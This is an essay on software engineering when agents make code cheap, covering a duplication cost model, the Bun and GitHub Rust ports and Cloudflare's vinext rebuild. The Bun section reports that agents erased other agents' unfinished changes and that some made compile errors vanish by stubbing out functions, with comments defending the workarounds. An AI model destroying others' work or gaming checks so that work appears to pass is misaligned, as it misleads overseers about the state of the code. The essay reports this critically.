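# Which software engineering practices still matter when code generation costs almost nothing

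## What engineering practices save and what they protect

Software engineering is the work of building programs and keeping them useful for as long as people depend on them. Google, in a book about its own methods, defines it as "programming integrated over time". A payroll system needs engineering because it must follow twenty years of changes in tax law while its first programmers leave and others replace them, whereas a script that someone runs once needs only programming. Over the decades, programmers have developed habits for building and maintaining long-lived systems. They test each change, ask a colleague to read it, avoid copying code, write documentation, use libraries (ready-made code that other people maintain) and think hard before rewriting anything that works.

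Those habits developed when code was slow to write. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Writing code is cheap now* (February 2026) that most developers needed a full day or more to produce a few hundred lines of clean, tested code. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step human direction. It can produce the same amount of code in minutes.

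Near-free code generation affects some engineering practices far more than others. Effort-saving practices mainly reduce human labour, now or later, while correctness-protecting practices mainly make faults in the running program fewer or less harmful. A practice that only saved typing has lost most of its value. Many practices do both, so it matters how much of each benefit a given practice provides.

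### How a change reaches its users

Suppose an online shop wants to let business customers pay by invoice. Someone first decides the rules, such as which customers qualify and what happens when one of them returns half an order. A programmer or an agent then finds the parts of the code that the change affects. The code is kept in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. After writing the new code, the author runs the test suite, a set of automated checks that run the program and compare its behaviour with what the shop expects. The suite should catch mistakes in the invoice feature and also regressions, where something that worked before the change, such as card payments, no longer works.

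The author then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to check. In code review, another person or agent reads the change and approves it or sends it back. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the main code. A release puts the merged code on the machines that customers use, often starting with a small share of them, while operators watch for errors. Maintenance continues for the rest of the program's life and includes fixing faults, updating libraries, adapting to new rules, and refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.

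Writing code was a minority of the work of maintaining software even before agents existed. Juergens and Deissenboeck (2010), in *How Much is a Clone?*, used three earlier studies to estimate how maintenance effort is divided. Implementation took about 26%, quality assurance (testing and inspection) 22%, and analysis and design 21%. Finding the code to change and tracing the consequences took 13%, and everything else, from delivery to meetings, took 18%. The studies defined their categories differently, so some of these shares rest on the two researchers' own experience. By these estimates, if implementation had taken no effort and nothing else had changed, total effort would have dropped by only about a quarter.

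### What became cheap and what did not

Producing code now takes little effort, and this includes repeated drafts, tests, documentation, translations into another programming language, and even whole programs, as the rewrites at Bun and GitHub show. Agents also help with other stages, because they can search a repository faster than any person and run tests repeatedly. But it still takes a great deal of effort to decide what to build, check that it works, understand it, and operate it once people rely on it.

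Checking code is hard to separate from understanding it. Three Dots' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* (August 2026) describes a non-critical feature that looked simple and came to 50,000 lines. The code seemed to work, which would have been enough for a side project, but this product had paying users, and the risk of an outage was too great to skip reading the code. The reviewer of an agent's code has to rebuild from nothing the context that a person who writes code by hand already has. The developer who wrote the article deliberately leaves some code unread, mostly user-interface code, where faults are visible and do little harm. Carson Gross of the htmx project, quoted in Nielsen's *Code is Cheap(er)* (2026), makes the general point that a language model produces code far faster than anyone can understand it.

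Operating software stays expensive because its costs arise outside the code. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Charity Majors (2026) agrees that producing code became "effectively free and instant" during 2025. But Majors, whose background is in keeping systems running, points out that people do not want financial transactions that complete only most of the time.

More code also means more maintenance. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026), James Shore modelled a team in which every month of coding creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in each year after that. After two and a half years, maintenance takes more than half of the team's time. If an agent then doubles output while each unit of code needs as much maintenance as before, total maintenance also doubles, and in the model the team loses the gain in speed after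 19 months. Shore says the inputs are guesses, and the model assumes that people do the maintenance with as much effort as before. That assumption now looks doubtful. In *Modern Engineering Values* (2026), the developer Christoph Nakazawa describes running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a loop on a game he had written by hand and no longer had time for, and it fixed 70 bugs. Shore allows for this, since an agent that speeds up maintenance itself is another way to avoid the problem.

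### Pricing labour near zero

We can therefore judge any practice by separating the labour it saves from the damage it prevents, and asking how much of its benefit remains when that labour costs almost nothing.

Duplication, the same or nearly the same code appearing in several places, makes a good worked case because the old advice against it rests on both grounds. Say a shop's rule for calculating sales tax exists in n copies, and the rule changes c times a year. One edit is unavoidable each time. The other n − 1 exist only because of the copying. Each of them costs e in labour, and each carries a chance q that whoever makes the change will miss that copy, in which case customers pay the wrong tax and the shop suffers damage F. The yearly cost of the duplication is then

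c(n − 1)(e + qF)

In an invented example, a piece of code has five copies and changes six times a year. Each edit costs $100, each extra copy has a one-in-twenty chance of being missed, and each miss causes $5,000 of damage. The four extra copies require 24 extra edits a year, costing $2,400 in labour and $6,000 in expected damage. (This ignores the labour saved when a copy is missed, which is too small to matter here.) The table shows what happens when an agent cuts the cost of an edit to $1, first with nothing else changed and then with one further change at a time.

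| Invented case | Labour per year | Damage per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits cost $100 | $2,400 | $6,000 | $8,400 |
| Edits cost $1 | $24 | $6,000 | $6,024 |
| Edits cost $1, and agents miss one copy in 100 | $24 | $1,200 | $1,224 |
| Edits cost $1, and the copies grow from 5 to 10 | $54 | $13,500 | $13,554 |

Labour fell by 99%, but the total fell by only 28%. The value of avoiding duplication therefore depends mostly on q and n, and agents could raise or lower either one. An agent that searches the whole repository before each edit will miss fewer copies than a tired programmer, but one that writes a new function instead of looking for the existing one will leave more copies behind. GitClear's record of 623 million changes can be used to check for this second tendency.

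The formula has a forerunner in Juergens and Deissenboeck's paper, which estimated that duplication raised maintenance effort by an average of 20% across eleven industrial systems, with a range from 5% to 75%. They counted only labour and did not quantify the damage from faults, though in earlier work with two colleagues they had traced 107 faults in eight systems to copies that programmers had accidentally changed inconsistently. The invented values of c and q are somewhat high for an ordinary copy, since *Frequency and Risks of Changes to Clones* (2011), an analysis of mature projects, found that most copies rarely change and that accidental misses are few. A duplicated tax rule is worth worrying about, but a copied snippet that nobody has touched since it was written is not.

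Practices take labour as well as saving it, and they now take less. If merging the five copies into one shared function once took $2,400 of a programmer's time and now takes $24 of an agent's, plus the cost of checking the result, then the case for merging them is stronger, even though keeping each copy also costs less. Willison draws this conclusion for refactoring in general, arguing that it is now so cheap that a team can afford to tolerate no minor flaws in its code. He says much the same of tests for unlikely cases, pages of documentation, and special screens for tracking down faults. Developers used to skip these because each took an hour they didn't have, but an agent can now produce one from a prompt.

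Some benefits fit neither column well. Thoughtworks' *Where does the rigor go?* lists four purposes of code review: teaching junior engineers, keeping the code consistent, catching errors, and creating trust, meaning that a colleague has looked at the work and is comfortable with it joining the shared code. The engineers Thoughtworks consulted were most willing to let machines catch errors, and they cared most about the teaching. So a team that replaces review with automated checks may find more faults but lose the process by which its members come to understand the system and answer for it. That loss eventually causes damage, when something breaks and nobody on the team knows why, but its cost is very hard to estimate in advance. Kailash Nadh (2026), in *Code is cheap. Show me the talk*, has a related worry that experienced developers who get everything done with agents have little reason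 left to train beginners.

### What practitioners think should survive

Chad Fowler's *Regenerative Software* (December 2025) gives the best statement of the view that programmers should drop habits formed when code was expensive. He argues that most software practices are ways of coping with code that is expensive to write and dangerous to replace. Programmers edit files in place, fear rewrites and take a long-lived codebase as a sign of quality. If code were cheap, they could discard an implementation and generate a new one, permanently keeping only the interfaces that connect parts of the system and the tests that define correct behaviour. Fowler still expects programmers to be careful. In *Relocating Rigor* (2026) he wrote that "if generation gets easier, judgment must get stricter", and he compared the change to the arrival of test-first programming around 1999, which looked reckless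 to outsiders but demanded more discipline than the planning it replaced.

Works on My Machine's *Entering Technical Debt's ZIRP Era* takes the thesis much further. It compares messy code to borrowing at zero interest and concludes that standards should fall because fixing code costs nothing. This treats F in the formula as another kind of e, but F is the harm done before the repair, such as wrong tax bills or lost orders, and a free repair does not undo it. For a prototype with no users, F is close to zero and the advice is sound. Charlie Graham's *Stop worrying about technical debt* (2026) is milder. It argues that fixing most imperfect code around an unproven idea can wait, but that architecture, the large-scale division of a system into parts, still deserves thought at the start.

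Willison accepts that code is now almost free to write, but he argues that good code is not. He defines good code as code that works and that its developers know works. It also solves the right problem, handles errors, stays simple, has tests and current documentation, and leaves room for later changes. Agents can help with most of this, but the person directing them still carries a substantial burden. He advises developers to distrust their sense of what is worth the time and, when a task seems too small to bother with, to start an agent on it anyway and check the result ten minutes later.

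Nakazawa writes as someone who has changed almost everything about how he works. Over 30 days in 2026 he changed about 15,000 lines a day, three times his rate a year earlier, and he rarely writes code by hand. Even so, his list of values for 2026 is fairly traditional:

- Strong ownership: small teams, often two or three people, who know their part of the system deeply.
- Taste, above all in choosing what is worth building.
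- Strict guardrails and fast feedback, such as automated tests and style rules that tell an agent within seconds that it has gone wrong.
- Context in the repository, because each agent session starts like a new employee who has not heard what the team agreed last month.
- Owning the stack: writing the core parts of a product oneself where one used to rely on other people's libraries.
- Option value: preferring changes that leave more future changes possible.

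Only the fifth item overturns an old rule, and it does so because the labour involved has changed. People used libraries because writing and maintaining the same code themselves was slow. The guardrails mostly lower q. Nakazawa says he is now "bottlenecked on exercising judgement", but his evidence is his own output on projects he knows intimately, and it may not apply to a company where hundreds of people share a codebase that none of them designed.

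In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Oren Eini, who writes as Ayende, thinks that maintainability still needs clear boundaries, a consistent architecture, and the ability to open a piece of code and see exactly what it does. He reviews changes to a project that is more than fifteen years old and has over a million lines. He argues that well-organised code limits how much anyone, human or agent, must read and edit to make a change, which reduces the work of checking as well as writing. He also argues against replacing old code with new code, however little the new code costs, because the old code, even if an agent wrote it, has been through review, testing and months of real use, and its replacement has been through none of these.

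Eini rests the second argument on Hyrum's Law, the observation that once a program has enough users, somebody will come to depend on each of its behaviours, including ones its makers never promised, such as its speed or the order in which it lists results. This is his real disagreement with Fowler. In another essay, which Majors quotes, Fowler asks engineers to imagine deleting the whole implementation of a system. If the idea frightens them, he says, it is because they don't know which behaviours the system must keep, and code becomes precious when that knowledge is recorded nowhere else. He proposes moving the knowledge into tests. Eini objects that nobody can list all of it, because developers don't know about some of the people who depend on their program until something those people relied on stops working.

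## Rewriting large programs at Bun and GitHub

Joel Spolsky made the best-known case against replacing old code in 2000, long before coding agents, in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* on his site Joel on Software. Netscape was about to publish the first test release of version 6.0 of its browser, almost three years after its last major version. It had never released a version 5.0, and its market share had collapsed in the meantime. Spolsky blamed Netscape's decision to rewrite the browser from scratch.

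Spolsky's objections concern labour, delay and lost knowledge. A company that rewrites a program pays for code it already has, and for two or three years it can sell only the old version and cannot respond to its competitors. (Microsoft once abandoned a rewrite of Word, which Spolsky calls a financial disaster but not a strategic one, because the company had kept developing the old version and could still sell it.) The knowledge is in the odd-looking lines that make programmers want to start again. A function that ought to be short runs to two pages because one line handles a computer without Internet Explorer, and another handles a user who pulls out a floppy disk halfway through. Each of those faults took weeks of real use to discover. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agreed, and pointed to the Linux kernel, whose developers tend to turn old code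 into new code step by step. Spolsky similarly advised tidying the working program one piece at a time.

Agents do most of the work of a rewrite and can finish it in days, so product development need not stop for years. But a rewrite from scratch can still lose fixes that nobody remembers making. Two large rewrites in 2026, at Bun and GitHub, therefore started from the old program. Agents ported it, meaning they translated it into another programming language, and ran the old tests on the result.

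### Compiler errors instead of a style guide

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for building programs, testing them and installing libraries. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in the Zig language, as he recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun's command-line program now gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun.

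In Zig, programmers manage memory themselves. Code that takes a piece of memory must give it back exactly once, after its last use. If it never does, the program leaks memory. If it gives the memory back twice, or keeps using it afterwards, the program may crash or corrupt its data. JavaScript manages memory automatically, so Bun has to pass data between two systems with different rules, which Sumner says was a major source of its instability. He lists 13 crashes and leaks that his team fixed in a single version, and calls them a small sample. The team was already running a memory checker on every change and feeding Bun random inputs around the clock, but these tools find a mistake only after someone has written it.

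One remedy was a style guide. The team would write down who is responsible for each piece of memory, add special types to track it, and require everyone to use them. This was the plan, and Bun's code already contained the first such types. But style guides are hard to enforce. Google's C++ guide is 31,000 words long, and it works only if authors remember the rules and reviewers notice when they forget.

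Rust enforces many of these rules through compiler errors, which Sumner calls "a better feedback loop than a style guide." In Zig, the programmer writes a clean-up instruction at every place that needs one, and a program with a missing instruction still compiles. In Rust, the programmer writes the clean-up once for each type of data, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of use. The compiler also rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it.

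A style rule makes a mistake less likely, but a compiler rule makes it almost impossible, whether a tired programmer or one of sixty agents writes the code, and it takes no reviewer time. The drawback of strict languages was the extra time programmers spent getting their code accepted. Agents now do most of that work, so the argument for strict languages is stronger, while long written rules that depend on memory look like a poor use of attention. However, a compiler cannot judge whether an invoice shows the right tax, and many style rules concern things no compiler can check.

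### Bun's port, step by step

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand, with no time for fixes or new features. He would never have approved that, so without the agents, the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory faults one at a time.

He decided to port everything at once and to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible, leaving improvements for later. He had ported code by hand when he first built Bun, and had concluded that a gradual port fills a program with temporary connecting code. The plan depended on Bun's test suite, which happened to be written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on either version.

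Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory behind every field of every data structure had to remain valid, which Rust requires and Zig leaves unstated, and recorded the results in a second document. Other agents checked its entries, and Sumner read both documents.

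The trial run covered three files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust version, two more compared it with the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner then started the same process on all 1,448 files. The agents were sharing one working copy of the repository, and within about two minutes some of them had run commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. At the peak, the agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

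The next step was to get the code to compile. Sumner wanted the Rust code split into about 100 separately compiled parts, and removing the circular dependencies between them exposed about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a work list. A script compiled one part, saved its errors to a file and grouped them by source file, and each agent took a share. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the functions that would not compile with empty ones, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem was gone. A program full of empty functions can still compile, so the list of errors was useful only because the reviewing agents checked how the errors were removed.

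The first program that compiled crashed as soon as it started. Once it could run tests, agents worked through the failures in the same way. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026, eleven days after the work began, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and the suite makes about 1.39 million checks on Linux. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged just over a million added lines. The tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

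Some early reports give more favorable figures. The newsletter *99% Bun-in-Rust, Codex Remote Control & the Rate-Limit Sleight of Hand* (11 May 2026) reports that Bun was ported in six days with 99.8% of tests passing. Sumner posted those numbers before the port was finished, and the 99.8% applied to only one version of Linux.

Throughout the port, at least two agents other than the one that wrote it reviewed each change. The reviewers started with the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught a memory error in code that asked a C library to close a connection to another program. Rust's automatic clean-up would have released the connection's memory while the library still needed it, and the library would then have released it again. The compiler accepted the code because it cannot check what a C library does with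 memory. When a mistake kept turning up, Sumner corrected the instructions that produced it and had the agents redo the code.

### Nineteen regressions

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in the Rust version, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

The clearest example involves an assertion, a line that states something the programmer believes must be true and stops the program if it is false. Programmers usually compile a program in two forms: a debug build for themselves, with extra checks, and a faster release build for users. One line of Bun added a file to the list that its development server uses to refresh a web page when the code changes, and checked that the file had landed in the expected place. Simplified, the original and its translation were:

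```
Zig:   assert(addFile(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so every build runs the code inside its brackets, which adds the file. Rust's `debug_assert!` is an instruction to the compiler, which removes the whole line from release builds, including the code that adds the file. Debug builds therefore worked, but users of the release build got an error when they edited certain projects that used React, a popular library for web interfaces. No test on a debug build could have found the fault, and a test on a release build would have needed that particular kind of project. Comparing the two lines was little help because they are almost identical. The reviewing agents also ran the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they may well miss the same mistakes.

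Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. An agent had put in the number 64 where the Zig version calculated a much larger one, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value. This cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was enough for the test suite but too few for some real projects. It also exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A close translation like this answers much of Spolsky's worry about lost knowledge, because it preserves all the fixes in the strange two-page function, but it also preserves the bugs.

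Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in Bun 1.4, the first version in Rust. In one test, building the same small project 2,000 times in a single process used 6,745 MB of memory before the rewrite and 609 MB after. Better leak-finding tools account for part of the improvement. But the team had already tried to fix that leak in Zig and had not merged the fix, partly because it was hard to be confident that it was right without automatic clean-up.

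The port reached its users slowly. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and a month later Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. The stable release came on 20 August, 100 days after the last Zig version. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written days before that release, Piirainen lists the missed dates, starting with a promise of 7 July, and calls the gap between releases Bun's longest since 2022. Anyone could install a test version in the meantime, so this freeze was much milder than Netscape's, but the eleven days of porting were clearly a small part of the job.

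The release notes, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues' *Bun 1.4* (2026), report over 2,900 fixed issues and up to 35% less memory use. These figures cover everything since version 1.3.0, including a change to how Bun allocates memory, so they are poor evidence for the port itself. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) describes an October follow-up that fixed another 166 issues. In November, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート, reported four things that broke when the blogger moved two small tools from 1.3 to 1.4, including a missing function and settings files that Bun now read more strictly. These look like ordinary changes between versions, and small edits to the tools fixed them all. Sumner's count of 19 regressions dates from six weeks before the stable release, so the final number is probably higher.

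### GitHub's port in 128 pull requests

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used the opposite method to port a program of similar size, the Copilot runtime. This is the part of GitHub's coding agent that manages sessions, runs tools and calls the AI models. It was written in TypeScript, and the team wanted a version that other programs could embed without including a JavaScript engine. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the work and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026).

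*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub's team replaced one component at a time in the main code, each in its own pull request. The new Rust was connected to the remaining TypeScript by N-API, a bridge that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) adds that the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, ran against the new code throughout. Engineers helped with the bridge and the build process and reviewed the changes. For one large component, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the repository. Sumner had wanted separate copies too, but Bun's repository was so large that the copies would have filled the disk.

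| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time spent porting | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Merges into the main code | 1 | 128 |
| Cost of tokens | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Stable releases during the port | 0 or 1 | 135 |
| Start of port to stable release of all of it | 109 days | about 100 days |

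Most surprisingly, the last row shows that the two programs took roughly the same time to get from the first translated code to a stable release, even though Bun's agents finished their port about nine times faster. Some of Bun's delay came from work on features unrelated to the port, and Claude Code's users had the Rust version after about six weeks. Meanwhile, GitHub published more than nine releases a week, and the rest of the team kept adding features.

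Small steps also make faults easier to find. If something broke during GitHub's port, an engineer can test for the fault halfway through the 128 pull requests and keep halving the range. Seven tests are enough to identify the pull request that caused it, and the pull requests average about 6,000 lines. Bun's repository holds thousands of intermediate versions from the port, but most of them could not run, so an engineer has to start with all million new lines. Sumner's close translation partly makes up for this, because each Rust file can be compared with its Zig original.

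A gradual port also gives each component weeks of real use while agents are still translating the later ones, so when users find a mistake, the team can change the instructions for the remaining components. If a component works badly, the team can restore the old one without giving up the rest. Bun's users, by contrast, could find the effects of `debug_assert!` only after the agents had translated every assertion in the program.

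Gradual ports have drawbacks too. Someone has to build a bridge between the old and new code and later remove it, and for three months the team works in two languages on a program that keeps changing. Sumner avoided all of this. The two programs are too different for their faults to show which method is safer, but agents have clearly weakened one reason for preferring small steps. A rewrite could once freeze a product for years, which is hardly a concern when a port takes eleven days. The other reason, that a small change is easier to check and undo, is as strong as before.

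### Unsafe code, unread code and interested authors

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits certain operations that the compiler cannot check. In July, Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 of these blocks, covering some 27,000 lines. Piirainen says this suggests that the port failed to deliver memory safety, which was its whole purpose. Sumner replies that the marked code makes up only about 4% of the total, that 78% of the blocks are a single line, usually a call into a C library or a pointer from C++, and that the share should shrink as the team tidies up. Zig had no such mark, so nobody could list the risky places. Sumner's answer is good but incomplete, because the risk is unevenly spread. Bun's worst faults came from passing data between its own code and the JavaScript engine, which is written in C++, and much of the unsafe code has to be at that boundary.

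Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, doubts that the language was the problem. In a response that Piirainen quotes, Kelley describes Bun's Zig code as "Hacks on top of hacks" and complains of its "Abuse of assertions". He may not have had this case in mind, but the line that broke page refreshing did hide real work inside an assertion, and a more careful style would have prevented that regression. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either, and says that its other users do not have Bun's bugs, but he and Kelley disagree about the remedy. Piirainen would have preferred disciplined Zig that people understand, and never saw Sumner seriously consider it. Sumner's account shows that he did, since the style guide was the original plan, but he expected it to be clumsier than Rust and to guarantee nothing.

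Reading a million lines at 500 an hour, a fairly brisk pace, would take one person about a year of full-time work. Sumner read a good deal of the Rust beside the Zig, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guides. He argues that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new, which is plausible for a close translation but becomes less so as agents rework the code. Piirainen found that an automated account had made 15,800 changes to Bun in a month, compared with Sumner's 790, and that over 5,000 pull requests were open. Sumner has said that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that no human read all 800,000 lines at GitHub either, although engineers reviewed the pull requests.

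Both main accounts come from people with a stake in the tools they used. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. He discloses this at the top of his article, but Piirainen says the project feels like an advertisement. Toub works for Microsoft and used the product he was porting. More usefully, Bun's code and tests are public, so outsiders can examine the translation and report what breaks. The hosting company Prisma tested the Rust version and found that the memory leaks and lost database connections it had experienced before were gone. The estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand are much less reliable, because "a year for three engineers" and, in Toub's case, "a year or two" for a team are guesses by people with reason to be proud of the result.

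In its publicity, GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović, who had used a similar headline, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub drove the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings that let programs in other languages use the new runtime. The $120,000 paid only for tokens. It excludes his teammates' time, the roughly three weeks of Toub's time that Engineer's Codex mentions, and the cost of the tests. Both ports depended on test suites that people had built before the work began, and a team without one would have to build it first.

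### When the tests are not enough

Other companies also rewrote large programs in 2026, including Shopify's mobile apps, X's website and Discord's desktop app, according to Engineer's Codex. It argues that rewrites suit agents because the old program serves as a specification, though its hidden behaviour is "exactly what agents miss". The choice of language has also become less binding. After Bun's port, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison, said that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two, and that this made Rust itself expendable.

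It is less clear how far this extends to the old systems of banks and governments. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise such systems within months. Bun's port showed that an even faster pace is possible, but Bun had over a million checks that didn't depend on the language it was written in. An old payroll system may have almost none.

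For such programs, the old version can serve as the test. When the developers of the Ladybird browser ported about 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine early in 2026, Willison reports, they required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes a similar comparison at the end of Mike Krieger's weekend port of a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript.

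Anthropic later faced a harder case with its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but the company had little reason to trust it. Engineers therefore compared the new service with the old one, while teams of agents traced and fixed the differences. This partly answers Eini's point that nobody can list every behaviour that users depend on, because a comparison needs no list. But it only reveals differences in requests that somebody makes, so a quirk that matters once a year, when a customer closes its accounts, may go unnoticed until then. That is a good reason to keep the old program running for a while after the new one seems finished.

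## Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js and the rule to reuse libraries

Programmers learn early to import a library rather than write the same code themselves. This saves labour, and the library includes fixes for faults that thousands of other projects have already found and reported. Agents have greatly reduced the labour, so the case for importing now depends mostly on the fixes. In February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare showed how much those fixes can matter when it used agents to rebuild Next.js, one of the most popular libraries on the web.

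### A new framework for $1,100

Next.js is a framework, a library large enough to structure a whole website. It matches each web address to the code that handles it, builds pages on the server, runs login checks and stores finished pages for reuse. Its developer, Vercel, also sells hosting. Cloudflare, a competing host, struggled to run Next.js sites because hosts other than Vercel have to convert the output of the framework's build tools. A converter existed, but new versions of Next.js kept causing problems for it.

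Steve Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Cloudflare built vinext, a replacement for Next.js that accepts the same code and settings but has a new implementation. Cloudflare had tried to build such a replacement once before and failed. Faulkner, an engineering manager, spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude and then set one task at a time. An agent wrote the code and its tests. If the tests passed, he merged the change, and if not, the agent read the errors and tried again. Other agents reviewed the pull requests. The work took less than a week, over 800 agent sessions and about $1,100 in tokens. By then vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface and had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some copied from Next.js.

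Faulkner argues that many layers of software exist only because people cannot hold a whole system in their heads, and that agents can do without them. But vinext is such a layer, with the same interface as Next.js, which it replaced. To build it, Cloudflare relied heavily on another dependency, Vite, a free build tool that packages code for browsers. A Vite plugin already supported one React feature that Faulkner says would have been "a dealbreaker" to build from scratch.

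### Alice gets Bob's account

Cloudflare called vinext experimental, though one customer was already using it on a public website. Within three days, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch (@rauchg), announced that his company had found seven security flaws in it, two of them critical. The security firm Hacktron ran its own AI on vinext overnight and got 45 findings. *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext* lists 24 that Pedhapati and Jaiswal checked by hand, some of which Vercel had also found. Both companies had a commercial interest in finding flaws, since Vercel makes the rival product and Hacktron sells this kind of search, but Hacktron published working attacks and Cloudflare fixed the flaws.

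The worst flaw mixed up people's sessions. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's data separate. The agent had chosen a simple way to do this that does not work on Cloudflare's own hosting, where vinext fell back on one store shared by every request. If Bob's request arrives while Alice's is waiting for a database, it can overwrite the store. When Alice's request resumes, it reads Bob's login details, and Alice may see Bob's account. The tests passed because they sent only one request at a time.

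Another flaw was in the cache where vinext stored responses from other services for reuse. Vinext labelled each response by the request's address and content, but not its login details. If Alice was the first to ask for "my profile", everyone who asked after her got Alice's profile. Next.js does not share responses to requests that carry login details. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that this rule grew out of failures in live systems and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. An agent that works only from those two sources cannot learn it. Bun's agents, by contrast, translated the old code file by file, which carries over undocumented rules.

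A third flaw let visitors skip the login check. Web addresses can replace a character with a code: `%61` means "a", and `%25` means the percent sign itself. vinext decoded each address twice, with the login check in between:

```
Visitor asks for:      /%2561dmin
After first decoding:  /%61dmin    login check: not /admin, so let it through
After second decoding: /admin      server sends the admin page
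```

Each piece of code worked correctly on its own, but the pieces interpreted the address differently. Next.js decodes an address once and uses the result everywhere.

vinext also had a less subtle flaw, which an ordinary test could have caught. It skipped the site's login check on every address that began with `/api`, where Next.js runs the check by default. Next.js has thousands of tests that exercise the whole framework, so Cloudflare had borrowed only part of the suite.

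### Old faults in the original

vinext's first beta came some 20 weeks after the announcement, according to *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced a production-ready version 1.0 on 28 September, and Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its hosting. So the rebuild succeeded, and seven months is quick for a project that several companies had attempted without success. But most of that time came after the week in which agents wrote the first version.

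The original Next.js was also less safe than its age suggested. In *How we're using AI to make Next.js more secure*, the Next.js team (2026) counts 51 security advisories between January and mid-November 2026, against 14 in all of 2025. Of those 51 flaws, 70% were in code at least a year old and 43% in code at least three years old. The team's explanation is that AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Some resembled flaws in vinext. For example, *September 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) describes a cache that left part of a request out of its labels and could therefore return the wrong content. In May, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that a new batch of Next.js flaws did not affect the latest version of vinext.

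Years of ordinary use therefore seem to remove some faults much better than others. Customers who see a stranger's profile will complain, but almost nobody types `/%2561dmin` by accident, so a flaw like that can last until someone looks for it. Agents can now do that at little cost, for libraries and in-house code alike. One search of Next.js protects every site that installs the resulting update, whereas a company with its own framework has to pay for its own search. But an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular library can use it against every site that runs the library until that site updates.

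### Libraries inside libraries

A library often imports other libraries and inherits their faults. Firerun's *Next.js Patches Two Unauthenticated RCEs in a Single Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw from August that let an attacker run code on a server with a specially made image. The flaw was in libheif, an image decoder that Next.js uses through another library, sharp. Many companies that chose Next.js had probably never heard of either library. libheif's developers had no fix ready, so Next.js turned off support for that type of image. A month later, Story and colleagues had to postpone fixes for two more serious flaws because of "upstream dependency delays".

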